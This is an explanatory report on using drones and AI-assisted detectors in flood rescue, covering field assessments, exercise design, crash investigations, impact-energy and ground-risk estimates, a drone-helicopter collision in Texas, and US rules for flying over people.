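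The laboratory has concentrated on "Blue" drones, which the US military has approved. In November 2024, eight pilots in Miami rated five of them on 15 criteria across three scenarios. Only the Skydio X10D met all the pilots' expectations, scoring 4.0 on a scale from 1 (met none) to 5 (exceeded them), according to UAS Vision's *NUSTL Publishes Assessment Report on Blue UAS for First Responders*.

The laboratory's 2026 assessment, which involved 26 public safety pilots, had a more worrying result. Three of the five approved drones could not fly in Manhattan, and radio links dropped at 50 feet (about 15 metres), according to a news summary in DroneXL's *FAA Bans Drones Along Entire US-Mexico Border Until October 2027*. Whether that was the drone's height or its distance from the pilot, it is very little for a search that may cover kilometres of river.

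The public report left out the scores of the Chinese drones. DroneXL obtained a restricted addendum in which two DJI models, the Matrice 4T and Matrice 30T, scored 4.6 and 4.3 at Hudson Yards in Manhattan, compared with 3.7 for the X10D. These ratings are harder to interpret than the link failures because pilots rated the drones against their own expectations, and those who normally fly DJI drones may prefer familiar controls. The X10D's drop from 4.0 in Miami to 3.7 in Manhattan could reflect the place, the pilots or both.

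New York is a hard place to fly drones, but they may face other difficulties elsewhere. City official Kaz Daughtry argued that a system that works there should work reliably in other US cities, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *FDNY expands autonomous drone technology for emergency response in New York City*. The laboratory's director was more cautious in an interview with AFCEA, a US association for military communications, warning that a drone that performs well on the southern border may not suit New York.

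Manhattan has a lot of radio noise, but it also has many working phone masts. A drone that sends its video over the phone network might work well there but lose its link in a flood like the one in Hengzhou. A flood service would learn more from a test in open country with the phone network switched off and the pilot several kilometres away.

### Dummies in the bayou

Experimental studies are difficult to run during real disasters, according to a 2022 review cited in *First Responder UAS Use in Post Disaster Environments* (Hunter, Quach and Smalling, 2025). Exercises are the nearest substitute because the organisers know how many simulated victims there are and where they placed them.

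Reid reports in the magazine *Civil Engineering* that researchers from Louisiana State University joined a week of US Coast Guard exercises near New Orleans in 2021. A camp beside a bayou stood in for a flooded neighbourhood. Trainees in small boats had to reach the buildings, find dummies lying near them, and bring the dummies back. On the first run, without a drone, the trainees took a wrong turn in the bayou and lost a lot of time.

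Before the boats left the marina for the next run, the university team launched a drone that cost about $1,000. It flew around the buildings to find the dummies, then returned and led the boats to them. A Coast Guard member stood beside the drone's pilot, watched the video and radioed directions to the crews. The Coast Guard said the work was much better and easier with the drone.

This is weak evidence that the drone made the rescue faster. Nobody timed the runs, and the trainees used the drone on their second trip through the bayou, when they might have avoided the wrong turn without it. The dummies were also outdoors, where a camera could see them, whereas many people in a flooded house are in an upper room or attic.

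A better design would have required few extra resources. The organisers could have used pairs of crews who didn't know the bayou, tossed a coin to decide which crew in each pair got the drone, and timed both. With five pairs, if the drone made no difference, the crews using it would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning every race. Five clear wins would therefore have been decent evidence that the drone helped, at least in that bayou and on those days.

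The exercise revealed a problem that no simulation or flying course would have shown. The boat crews disliked the constant radio directions because too many other people were using the channel. They wanted silent signals, but a small drone is hard to see unless it is close. The researchers proposed coloured lights on the drone, with green for "follow me", yellow for a hazard ahead and red for "stop". A useful follow-up would test whether tired crews can see and correctly read those lights in rain and glare.

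The cargo test at Devighat in Nepal was simpler but gave planners measurements of load and flight time. Neither exercise tested a detector. The forest experiments with 42 hidden people tested one, but on dry ground.

Exercises that test a detector over water can use dummies or volunteers. A dummy can safely float down a fast river or lie under driftwood, but unless the organisers heat it, it is as cold as its surroundings and almost useless for testing a thermal camera. Volunteers are warm and move naturally, but no responsible organiser would put them in fast, muddy floodwater. A good exercise could put volunteers on roofs and banks, and heated dummies in the water.

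### What a real rescue can show

A real rescue tests the aircraft, software and crew together in the conditions they are meant for. But published accounts tend to describe successes, as they did for the recent floods. DroneXL (2026) keeps a page of search-and-rescue missions, including one in which Vienna police found a hiker in 75 minutes and another in which a Florida team found a lost man at 3 a.m. The page doesn't include the number of searches that found nobody, so readers can't work out a success rate from it.

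The same page reports that the rescue pilot Kyle Nordfors credits drones with saving 25 to 30 lives and cutting searches from 4.5 hours to under one hour. These figures may well be right for his searches, but they are harder to apply elsewhere without the number of searches, the terrain and the reasons for sending a drone to some and not others. For example, crews may launch drones mostly in good weather and open country.

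Rescue services could learn much more from their own flights by keeping the pictures. They could then calculate a detector's recall in a real flood, a figure nobody has at present. When ground teams later find people, a reviewer can check whether each person was in a photograph and whether the detector marked them. If 12 of the people were in areas the drone had photographed and the detector had marked 5 of them, its recall for that group was 42%. The figure would tend to be too high because it would leave out anyone who was never found, and those people were probably the hardest to see.

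Drone crashes in service get more attention than uneventful flights. On 30 June 2026, a New York police drone fell near an official World Cup fan zone in Brooklyn, and its battery caught fire on the pavement. The drone was a Skydio X10, closely related to the model that had scored highest in Miami. sUAS News' *Drone as first responder?* (2026) contrasts the crash with the manufacturer's promise of "zero-failure security".

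One crash disproves a promise that a drone will never fail, but it doesn't show how often the drone will fail. If the police had flown that model for 10,000 hours with only this failure, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about one failure in 400,000 hours to one in 1,800. A rescue service would want a much narrower interval before flying the drone over a crowded roof.

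### How many flight hours does a safety claim need?

Suppose a drone flies for *n* hours without a failure. As with the accident-free lifts in Hengzhou, this may be partly luck. The usual approach is to find the highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of such a clean record. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour:

- chance of no failures in *n* hours: e^(−λn)
- set this to 0.05 and solve: λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

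After 300 flight hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 100 hours. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, or 72,000 flights of 25 minutes each.

A failure during the test doesn't make the claim impossible, but it does raise the number of hours.

| Failures during the test | Hours needed to show fewer than one failure in 10,000 hours |
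|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The team must set the length of the test in advance. If it plans 30,000 hours, has a crash and then extends the test until the results pass, it gives itself several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds. It should also define a failure in advance. A fall clearly counts, but the team might excuse an unplanned landing in a field, even though the same landing in a flood would lose the drone.

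A drone that only just meets the target of one failure in 10,000 hours will probably fail the test, because it has only a 5% chance of flying 30,000 hours without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, a drone must average about one failure in 134,000 hours.

All of this assumes that the test flights resemble rescue flights. Thirty thousand hours over dry farmland in good weather are evidence of reliability only in those conditions. They include few chances for rain to get into a motor or for a camera-based position estimate to drift with moving water. If a fault occurs only in heavy rain, the relevant *n* is the number of hours flown in heavy rain, which may be close to zero.

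### Why an update restarts the count

The formula estimates the failure rate of one system. When a manufacturer changes the flight software, the change may fix one fault and introduce another, so the new version has its own failure rate. The formula gives no way to count hours flown with the old software toward that estimate. Engineers can argue, often correctly, that a small change is harmless, but they base that argument on an analysis of the code, not on the flight record.

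This argument is harder to make for learned software. A programmer can read a few changed lines of ordinary code and work out what they affect. Retraining a neural network can change millions of numbers at once, and nobody can tell by reading them which situations the drone will now handle differently.

Frequent software updates make this much testing unrealistic. If a manufacturer released new flight software every three months and wanted 30,000 failure-free flight hours for each version, it would have to keep about 14 drones in the air day and night, or fly about 41 drones for eight hours a day, to finish testing one version by the time the next was ready.

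A detector is easier to retest than steering software, because the team can run the new version on stored pictures from earlier flights and compare the results within a day. If new steering software turns left where the old version turned right, the stored video doesn't show what the drone would have seen next, so the team needs a simulation or more flights. Keeping the detector separate from the flight controls therefore makes sense, so that the test results for one still hold after the other is updated.

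### What would a convincing flood trial look like?

Trials of whether AI-assisted drones find flood victims should use sites the developers have never seen. An independent team should choose the sites, place the targets and keep their positions secret. It should leave some sites without targets, because a crew that expects to find someone at every site will look longer and accept more doubtful marks than a crew on a real search.

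Some targets should move. The organisers could release warmed dummies upstream with satellite trackers that record their positions every second. A mark would count as a hit if it fell within, say, 20 metres of the dummy's position when the drone took the picture. Other targets should lie partly under water, under driftwood or coated in mud, and the trial should report recall for each group separately. Otherwise, good results on easy rooftop targets could hide a failure to find any targets in the debris.

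The trial also needs runs in rain and darkness. If rain grounds the drone, the organisers should keep the run in the results and count every target at that site as missed, because people stranded there would have had no help from that drone.

Before the first flight, the organisers should publish the software version, the detector's threshold, the definition of a hit and the main measure of success. A sensible main measure is the share of targets that a boat or ground crew reaches within an hour. It accounts for both missed targets and false alarms, because checking a false alarm leaves the crew less time to reach someone. Recall alone ignores false alarms, so a detector that marks every log could score well. The organisers should still count the false alarms, because a service with more boats could check more of them.

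The comparison group should be crews who pilot the drone and watch the pictures themselves. Both groups need the same aircraft, flying time and number of people. If the AI-assisted crews had three extra people to check the software's marks, nobody could tell whether the software or the extra staff had caused any difference in results.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If human crews reached 60% of the targets and AI-assisted crews reached 75%, each group would need about 150 independent targets for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But targets at the same site share the same light, water and debris, so their outcomes may be correlated. With 10 targets per site and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes at the same site, the number needed would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 290 targets, or 29 sites, per group.

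The organisers could reduce that number by having both groups search every site, in random order, with the targets in new positions for the second search. A muddy or heavily wooded site would then be harder for both groups, so much of the difference between sites would cancel out.

Even results from all 29 sites would be little evidence of whether the drone is safe to fly over people. If each AI-assisted search lasted an hour and none ended in a crash, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the drone crashes less than about once every ten hours.

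## What can go wrong when a drone flies over people in a flood?

Most small rescue drones have four rotors and no wings to glide on. If one motor or propeller fails, the drone usually tumbles and falls almost straight down, and it can injure someone underneath. Even a drone with no fault can do harm by getting in a helicopter's way or giving rescuers wrong information about where people are.

### Water, motors and batteries

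In March 2019 a drone was filming a schools' cross-country race near Leeds when the rain got heavier. The pilot turned it back, and it flew about 10 metres above people. Within a minute or so, it flipped over close to its landing site and fell 3 metres to the ground, injuring nobody. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated this crash and similar ones, and its report, *DJI Matrice 210* (2020), is still a good guide to what makes these drones fall.

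Each motor has a speed controller under it, a small circuit board that sets how fast the motor turns. Water can short-circuit it or make it send the wrong signals. The examiners found moisture in one of the four controllers, but DJI blamed a fault in a different one, so water may not have caused this crash. Other accidents point more strongly to water. The AAIB listed 16 accidents with technical failures in the same model series, and six of them happened in rain or drizzle. It often rains in Britain, so that count proves little by itself, but DJI also attributed 4 of 44 accidents worldwide to water in the controllers. It attributed another 12 to the motors, which can be damaged by dust, sand or an earlier knock, and could not explain 17.

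DJI told pilots not to fly in more than 10 mm of rain an hour, which is well above the 4 mm an hour at which the UK Met Office calls steady rain heavy. But pilots had no guidance on how to judge the rainfall. The seals also wear out with use, and the laboratory that certified the drone ran its motors without propellers. Newer models have better weatherproofing, though a rating based on laboratory tests of a new drone may still overstate how well an old one withstands a storm.

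Police in Leicester had lost a drone of the same model two weeks before the race. The pilot knew rain was likely but thought the weather was suitable because of the drone's rating. After about five minutes, a motor failed at 90 metres. The pilot shouted a warning, and the drone hit the ground about five seconds after it began to fall, according to the AAIB (2020).

Batteries caused five of the 16 failures. A fault in the batteries' built-in software stopped all four motors at once, at heights from 4 to 84 metres. The AAIB (2019) found that in one of these cases the display showed 75% charge when the battery was almost empty. A rule that sends the drone home at 25% charge can't prevent a failure like this because it relies on the same faulty reading.

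### Wind, lost signals and wires

Many accidents happen only when several things go wrong together. During a police operation over Poole in November 2020, one of a drone's two batteries disconnected soon after take-off, which restricted its top speed. At 400 feet (about 120 metres) the wind was stronger than forecast and faster than the drone could now fly, so it drifted out of sight and lost its link. When the charge ran low, it began to land automatically, hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a balcony, according to the AAIB's *UAS DJI Matrice M210 Version 1 Safety Recommendation Document*. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) reports that a few people were walking along a path about 30 metres away.

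If a drone with a top speed of 12 metres per second heads home into a wind of 15 metres per second, it drifts backwards at 3 metres per second, or 180 metres a minute.

A drone had a similar problem in Brixton, London, in 2018, when it could not hold its position in high wind. The position warning and the automatic attempt to return home together triggered a software error, and the drone started to land in the wrong place. It then lost its link to the pilot, probably because a five-storey building stood between them, and hit a tree, the AAIB found. DroneDJ's *UK drone crash leads to safety recommendations for pilots* (2020) describes another accident, in which a larger drone had just begun an automated survey when its satellite position and compass went wrong at about 65 feet. It switched to a mode in which the pilot has to fly by hand, and crashed in a residential area. A pilot who has been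 watching a programmed flight has very little time to take over from that height.

Wires are a simpler and common hazard. In August 2025, police in Sheerness, Kent, launched a 4 kg drone to look for a suspect after a reported assault. The drone struck a telegraph cable during take-off and fell on a child, who needed hospital treatment for hand injuries. The pilot had not noticed the cable during the "rapid deployment", according to the AAIB (2026). The AAIB relied largely on the pilot's report because it thought a full investigation was unlikely to produce new safety findings. DroneXL (2026) criticised that decision. The criticism seems fair, because it would have been useful to know how much time the crew had to look for cables, and flood crews work under the same pressure.

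An automatic return can also lead a drone into wires. In October 2025, a drone at Kettering was flying back at low level when its battery rule triggered a return home. It climbed, as drones normally do on such returns to clear obstacles, and hit a power line. Six weeks later, a crew near Durham was searching for a missing person at night when the same kind of return began. The pilot cancelled it, flew by hand and hit a power line that nobody had seen, according to a later AAIB list (2026). Because one drone crashed under automatic control and the other under manual control, mapping the wires before take-off and starting back with more charge would have helped more than relying on either the software or the pilot.

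A load hanging from a drone can also hit someone. If a drone carrying a pack on a 10-metre line at 5 metres per second stops abruptly, the pack rises about 1.3 metres and swings nearly 5 metres to the side, enough to reach someone standing well clear of the drop point. If the line breaks while a 10 kg pack is 10 metres up, the pack lands with about 980 joules of energy. Crews can reduce both dangers by slowing down early and lowering the load beside people instead of above them.

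### How hard does a falling drone hit?

The energy of a fall is the drone's mass times gravity times height. For a 4 kg drone at 60 metres:

4 × 9.81 × 60 ≈ 2,350 joules

Air resistance takes some of this. A falling object speeds up only until the drag equals its weight, at a terminal speed *u*. After a fall from height *h*, its speed *v* is given by:

v² = u² (1 − e^(−2gh/u²))

If the drone's terminal speed were 30 metres per second, it would hit at about 26 metres per second with about 1,300 joules of energy, 44% less than it would have without drag.

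Counting on that reduction would be unwise. In December 2020 a much smaller drone, weighing 1.39 kg, lost a propeller over a housing estate in Scotland. It turned upside down, and the remaining propellers drove it towards the ground. The AAIB's *DJI Phantom 4 RTK* (2021) estimates that it hit a back garden at 36 metres per second with about 900 joules of kinetic energy, only 6% less than if it had fallen 70 metres without air resistance. The drone was almost new, with four hours of flight time. A photograph it took moments earlier shows someone 10 metres from where it landed.

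Either figure for the 4 kg drone is far above the level at which a blow to the head causes severe damage. The AAIB cites research for Australia's aviation regulator that classed blows to the head of 40 to 120 joules as dangerous and anything above 120 joules as causing severe damage. A 4 kg drone reaches 120 joules after falling about 3 metres. An industrial calculator for dropped objects suggests that even the 1.39 kg drone could kill someone wearing a hard hat if it fell from 8 metres.

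### The risk to people on a roof

Engineers estimate the danger to people on the ground by multiplying four numbers:

expected deaths per hour = failures per hour × area struck × people per square metre × chance of death if hit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the critical area as all the ground where a falling drone would hit a person standing there, so it is larger than the drone. A fixed-wing drone comes down at a shallow angle and can sweep a long strip of ground, and EASA guidance uses that case as the cautious default. A drone with rotors that drops vertically hits a much smaller area.

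Here is the sum for a drone hovering over ten people on a roof:

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per flight hour | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Area struck | 1.5 m² | A drone 0.8 m across and a person 0.6 m across |
| People per square metre | 0.2 | Ten people on 50 m² of roof |
| Chance of death if hit | 0.8 | Assumed from the energy of the fall |

The product is 0.000024 deaths an hour, or one death in about 42,000 hours of hovering. Hovering over the roof for ten minutes has a 1 in 250,000 chance of killing someone.

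Ten people on a roof have a density equivalent to 200,000 per square kilometre. A drone flying over them would be 200 times more dangerous per hour than the same drone over a town with 1,000 residents per square kilometre. The top band in the official table reproduced in CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* starts at 50,000. Census figures are a poor guide in a flood, because most of the town may be empty and everyone who stayed may be standing on a few roofs, which are what a search drone is sent to find.

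The failure rate is the least certain of the four. The company that lost its drone in Scotland had assumed a value in its risk assessment because it had no published rates to use, and the regulator's standard assessment did not use failure data either. The AAIB had received reports of 73 drones going out of control in about six years, but nobody had counted the hours that drones flew without trouble. The AAIB recommended that the regulator collect those hours. It suggested that, until then, the regulator consider banning flights over bystanders by drones that would hit the ground with more than 80 joules.

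Police figures give, at best, a rough idea of how often drones crash. According to DroneXL, UK police sent out drones more than 26,000 times in the six months to March 2025, and the AAIB received ten notifications about police drones in roughly three years. At a constant rate of use, that would be about one notification for every 15,000 deployments. But police use has probably grown, and some crashes may go unreported. The National Police Chiefs' Council has admitted that safety records are kept on officers' personal drives. Heavy rain could also make the true crash rate in a flood many times higher, and expected deaths would rise proportionally.

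### Why can't they just move?

People in a street have a small chance of getting out of the way of a falling drone. It takes a little over three seconds to fall from 50 metres, and in that time someone has to notice the problem, shout a warning and be understood. On a roof, the water and the rotors may drown out the shout. Anyone who does hear it has nowhere to go, because the edge is only a few steps away in any direction, and people may be holding children or supporting someone who can't stand. They may also have moved closer together to wave at the drone, which puts more people underneath it.

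Halving a drone's height from 60 to 30 metres halves the impact energy to about 1,180 joules, which is still ten times the level that causes severe damage. Flying lower also brings the drone closer to wires and trees and gives everyone less warning. The company in Scotland had listed a maximum height among its safety measures, but its permission also required it to fly at least 50 metres above bystanders. The AAIB said a fall from 50 metres would very likely kill someone, so the maximum height did not make an injury any less severe.

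A parachute reduces the last factor, the chance of death. A 4 kg drone slowed to 5 metres per second would land with 50 joules of energy. If that cut the chance of death from 0.8 to 0.01, the risk would fall by a factor of 80, provided the parachute always opened. If it failed to open one time in ten, the average chance of death would be about 0.09, and the risk would fall by a factor of only 9.

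Parachutes also need height to open, so a strict height limit can make them useless. In April 2026 a drone went out of control at a Welsh airport while changing from vertical to forward flight. An observer triggered its parachute, but the drone hit the ground before the canopy could fill, according to another AAIB list (2026). From 60 metres the canopy would have time to open, but the drone would then take up to 12 seconds to come down, and a wind of 10 metres per second could carry it 120 metres in that time, perhaps into the river or a power line. Network Rail, Britain's rail operator, considered parachutes but worried that one might open by accident and tangle in overhead electric cables.

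The simplest protection is to keep the drone off to one side and point the camera at the roof. The distance must allow for the drone's speed. A drone moving at 10 metres per second that loses power at a height of 60 metres travels up to 35 metres forward as it falls, so if it is flying straight towards a roof, it can fail well short of the roof and still hit it. It is safer to fly past at a distance, or to approach slowly and stop early.

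### The helicopter collision in Kerr County

The Texas collision shows that a drone can endanger people in the air and that officials can quickly misread the cause. On 7 July 2025, three days after the flood, a Black Hawk helicopter hit a drone near Ingram in Kerr County and made an emergency landing. The city of Kerrville said a private drone had flown into restricted airspace, according to KSAT's *Drone strikes rescue helicopter over Hill Country flood zone* (2025). Officials called the crash "entirely preventable", and the city reminded the public that flight restrictions "are not suggestions", according to the Washington Examiner's *Private drones interfering with search efforts in Texas floods, officials say*.

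Some of those officials had been on board. The Kerr County Lead's *Drone strikes helicopter carrying Kerrville city officials during flood recovery* lists three council members, the city manager, his deputy and four crew. They were on the crew's first flight to get to know the area before starting a systematic search. One council member felt a vibration as the helicopter came down. The pilot then told him they had hit a drone, probably a personal one.

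The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record, reposted in *Sikorsky UH-60 Black Hawk incident occurred on July 7, 2025* (2025), identifies the drone as a DJI Mavic 3T that the state police were using on a mapping mission for the flood response. One pilot flew it while a second listened to the radio and watched the sky. If they heard an aircraft nearby, they brought the drone down to 50 feet and waited. This time they saw and heard nothing until they lost contact with the drone and watched the helicopter land.

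The accounts differ on important details. According to DroneXL (2025), city officials later passed on testimony from a state legislative hearing that the drone had "flown too high and stalled". A four-rotor drone can't stall the way an aeroplane does, and the city did not explain what it meant by the word. *Drone Strikes Texas-Flood Rescue Helicopter* reports that the drone was returning home automatically and the helicopter was undamaged. But according to the NTSB record, the team was flying the drone by hand to the start of its programmed grid, and the helicopter's tail rotor was substantially damaged. The NTSB record is the better source, though its account of the flight comes from the drone's pilot and it doesn't assign a cause.

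The rules for keeping the aircraft apart look like the main weakness, because a height gap offers little protection if one side can cross it without telling the other. The drone pilot said the rules were passed on by word of mouth. They kept drones at or below 200 feet and crewed aircraft at or above 400 feet, unless the crewed aircraft had a specific need to fly lower. The Lead gave the drone limit as 150 feet and the height of the collision as 250 feet. If that height is right, the drone was above its limit by either account, and the helicopter was 150 feet below its normal minimum, though the exception may have allowed this.

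An airspace closure is meant to keep out everyone who has no part in the rescue. In the United States, the FAA draws the boundary and bars other aircraft, and drone pilots who ignore it can be fined up to $75,000. Detection equipment picks up the signals a drone sends out, and officials can then trace the operator through the drone's serial number. Closures are worth having because unauthorised drones can endanger aircraft. The Lead reported that two more appeared after the helicopter landed, and in 2017 a private drone hit an Army helicopter inside a restricted area near New York. Its operator had deliberately flown it 2.5 miles (4 km) away, far out of sight, according to Plane & Pilot's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Black Hawk/Drone Collision*.

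But both aircraft in Kerr County had permission to be there, so neither a closure nor a fine would have kept them apart. Their pilots needed to know each other's positions. A drone descending at 5 metres per second takes about nine seconds to drop from 200 feet to 50. If the pilot needs another five seconds to react, the team has to notice a helicopter flying at 50 metres per second when it is at least 700 metres away, which is hard in a wooded valley if nobody announces it on the radio. A receiver that shows nearby aircraft on the pilot's screen, like the one the volunteers used elsewhere in the Texas search, gives more warning, but only of helicopters that transmit their position. It would also help to have one coordinator who clears each drone flight and tells its crew before any helicopter flies low.

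Luck also affected the outcome. The Black Hawk is a heavy military helicopter, and it landed safely. In December 2023 a small DJI drone substantially damaged a light Robinson R44 helicopter over Florida, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, and the three people on board also escaped unhurt. Even when no one is hurt, a damaged helicopter can't help with flood rescue. The Army had to fly in parts before the Black Hawk could leave for full repairs, while six people from Camp Mystic were still missing.

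### When the drone works and the information is wrong

A drone can fly perfectly and still contribute to a death if it passes over someone and the team marks the area as clear. A search can't give the certainty that "clear" implies. By the updating rule that search planners use, there might still be an 18% chance that the person is there after a search finds nothing. Showing that figure on the map gives the team a reason to look again, whereas marking the area "clear" sends the boats elsewhere and may keep them away for the rest of the day. Rescue services should therefore treat the label as seriously as a motor fault.

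False alarms also put boat crews at risk. If a detector flags 20 uncertain sightings and each takes a crew 15 minutes to check, the crew spends five hours in fast water among debris, possibly without finding anyone. Anyone waiting elsewhere also waits five hours longer. Sending the drone back for a closer picture first would be much safer and would probably resolve most of the sightings.

The third danger is that operators trust the software too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. The AAIB described a case from May 2026 in which a pilot inspecting high-voltage lines in London flew using the drone's camera view and relied on its automatic obstacle avoidance. The drone hit a power line, which the system was not designed to detect.

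Florida emergency managers made a similar mistake with a map when they largely ignored the roads that software had marked as undamaged. In both cases, people took the lack of a warning from the software as a sign of safety. After a few hundred images with no marks, a tired reviewer may stop looking. Too many false alarms can instead lead people to dismiss a real one.

Spot checks of unmarked pictures provide less assurance than they seem to. If a reviewer closely examines 300 unmarked pictures out of 8,000 and finds nobody, up to 1% of the unmarked pictures, or about 80, could still contain someone, by the same reasoning as for failure-free flight hours. A better way to check the reviewers is to slip in a few old pictures known to show a victim and see whether they notice. The software could display what it can't detect in the current conditions, so that an unmarked picture taken at dusk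 would carry a warning. Run-time monitors, simple programs that take over when the main software malfunctions, can stop a dangerous manoeuvre but can't detect that a person has been missed.

### Is it safer to wait for a boat or helicopter?

These risks can only be judged against the danger of not flying. Network Rail made this comparison for its surveys, weighing the chance that a drone would injure someone against the danger to workers who would otherwise have to go near the tracks. In a flood, the people at risk if a drone doesn't fly include both those who are stranded and the boat crews.

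For the ten people on the roof, ten minutes of hovering carried an expected 0.000004 deaths. If the flight brings a boat sooner and lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000, a modest assumption if the water is rising, it saves an expected 0.01 lives. That is 2,500 times the expected deaths from the drone. Even if the drone were 100 times less reliable than assumed, the flight would still save about 25 times as many lives as it would be expected to take. Uncertainty about the failure rate therefore matters less than it first appears when people are in real danger and nobody knows where they are.

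The answer changes if the team already knows about the roof, the building is sound and a boat is on its way. Sending a second drone for better pictures then brings almost no benefit, so even a small risk is hard to justify. The risk is also greater if a helicopter is working nearby. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, and each of the nine people on board would have a 10% chance of dying in one, the expected loss is 0.00009 lives, more than 20 times the risk from a falling drone. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a team should worry at least as much about the drone hitting a helicopter as about it falling on people on the roof. They also exclude any harm to people who would have to wait for rescue if the helicopter were grounded.

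Lifting someone out, as pilots did in Guangxi, is a much harder choice, because any failure drops the passenger. If one lift in 100 ended in a fatal fall, a lift would be worth attempting only for someone with a more than 1% chance of dying before other help arrived. Someone on a solid roof with a boat 20 minutes away probably faces a lower risk than that, so a drone would help them more by dropping a life jacket and a radio.

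## When may a drone fly over people without a pilot watching it?

An American rescue crew usually needs a waiver or an emergency approval before its drone flies out of the pilot's sight or hovers over the people the crew is looking for. In the European Union, a search run by a public authority falls outside the common drone rules, and each country decides which rules apply instead.

These permissions concern the aircraft, the pilot, the place and the people below. A crew doesn't need an aviation regulator's approval to run a detector on the drone's pictures, so permission to fly is not evidence that the detector can find people. Software that steers the drone raises the separate question of how a regulator can approve a program that learned its behaviour from data.

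### Flight over people under Part 107

Part 107 of the US aviation regulations, *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (eCFR), covers drones that weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kg). The pilot or a visual observer must be able to see the drone with the naked eye throughout the flight. A pilot may fly only one drone at a time, normally no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres), and must give way to all other aircraft. Visibility must be at least 3 miles (4.8 km), which rules out many flights in heavy rain.

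A drone may fly over its own crew, and over people whose roof or parked vehicle would protect them if it fell. People standing on top of a roof have no such protection. The FAA counts only the drone's crew as participants, so the exception doesn't cover a boat crew that the drone is guiding. To fly over anyone else without a waiver, the drone has to meet one of four sets of conditions, which eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings* gives in full:

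| Category | The drone | Flight over people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs at most 0.55 pounds (250 g) and has no exposed rotors that would cut skin | Allowed; sustained flight over an open-air assembly also requires remote identification |
| 2 | Would cause less injury than a rigid object passing on 11 foot-pounds (15 joules); same rotor rule; no safety defects | As for Category 1 |
| 3 | As Category 2, but with a limit of 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) | Never over an open-air assembly; otherwise only in passing, or at a closed site where everyone has notice |
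| 4 | Has an FAA airworthiness certificate | Allowed if the operating limits permit it; same rule for assemblies as Category 1 |

Remote identification is a radio signal that gives the drone's identity and position.

The limits in Categories 2 and 3 apply to the energy an impact transfers to a person, which can be less than the drone's full energy if the drone crumples or glances off. The limits are still very low for a rescue drone. A 4 kg drone reaches the Category 3 limit of 34 joules after falling 87 cm. A parachute would have to slow it to 4.1 metres per second to bring its full energy down to that limit, or to 2.7 metres per second for the Category 2 limit of 15 joules. The parachute in the earlier example would leave it with 50 joules. That drone might still qualify for Category 3 if its frame absorbed enough of the energy by bending, but the manufacturer would have to show this by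 test, analysis or inspection.

Category 1 has no energy limit, but a 250 g drone carries little equipment and copes poorly with strong wind. A Category 3 drone could pass over people on its way down a river, but it couldn't hover over them unless the site was closed and everyone inside knew a drone might fly overhead. Stranded residents may not know this. Ten people crowded onto a roof might also count as an "open-air assembly", a term that Part 107 does not define.

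Someone must still be able to see a drone that meets one of these categories. Part 107 lets a pilot break any of its rules to deal with an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action. That could cover a pilot who dives the drone over a crowd to avoid a helicopter, but it probably doesn't cover a crew that knew about the emergency before take-off.

### Waivers and emergency approvals

According to the FAA's *Public Safety Toolkit*, a rescue service can fly as a civil operator under Part 107 or as a public aircraft operator under Part 91, the general flight rules. Volunteer fire departments and some ambulance services may not meet the legal definition of a public aircraft operator, in which case they would have to fly under Part 107.

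A single FAA waiver, the Public Safety Organization Shielded Operations Waiver, allows public safety organizations to fly drones out of the pilot's sight, over people and over moving vehicles during emergencies. According to DRONELIFE, the drone can go up to one mile (1.6 km) from the pilot without visual observers.

According to an FAA guide (2025), the drone needs flashing anti-collision lights, remote identification, and guards or another way to keep its rotors from cutting skin. If it weighs more than 0.88 pounds (400 g) with this equipment, it also needs a parachute that meets an industry standard. The pilot needs a receiver for ADS-B, the signal many crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position. The waiver keeps the 3-mile visibility rule and the duty to give way, and it covers only one drone at a time. An agency can deliver a life jacket or a phone to someone but can't charge for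 the flight, though another agency may reimburse its costs.

The guide gives two incompatible height limits. One is 100 feet above an obstacle or the lowest height at which the parachute works, whichever is lower. The other is 200 feet above obstacles or the parachute's minimum height, whichever is higher. If the trees are 50 feet tall and the parachute needs 120 feet, the first limit is 120 feet, so the parachute would work only at the very top of the permitted range. The second limit is 250 feet. The second version makes more sense, but a crew has to follow the limit in its waiver.

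"Shielded" means the drone stays low and close to buildings or trees, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. This protects less in a flood, because rescue helicopters also fly low. A wide flooded plain may also have few buildings or trees to stay close to.

If the waiver doesn't cover a flight, the agency can request emergency approval through the Special Governmental Interest (SGI) process. According to the FAA's *Emergency Situations*, search and rescue qualifies, and an agency can phone for an immediate decision. Approval can take minutes if the drone will stay within the pilot's sight. Approval to fly beyond the pilot's sight takes longer and typically requires the FAA to close the airspace to other traffic first. If the FAA refuses, the agency must stay within its existing permissions or change its request.

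Zoldi writes in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* that the FAA staffs this service at all hours, but crews often try to learn the system after a disaster has begun. Officials urged agencies to open an account and practise beforehand. Before buying a drone, they advised, agencies should ask the FAA whether it is on the list of aircraft approved for flight over people. Otherwise, a city could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on drones that can't legally fly the missions it bought them for.

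Government agencies that fly under Part 91 can get a combined waiver and airspace authorisation that lasts 48 months. According to the FAA's *Public Aircraft Public Safety Operation CoW COA FAQ*, this approval replaces several older ones, including one for short "tactical" flights beyond the pilot's sight, which the FAA no longer offers to new applicants.

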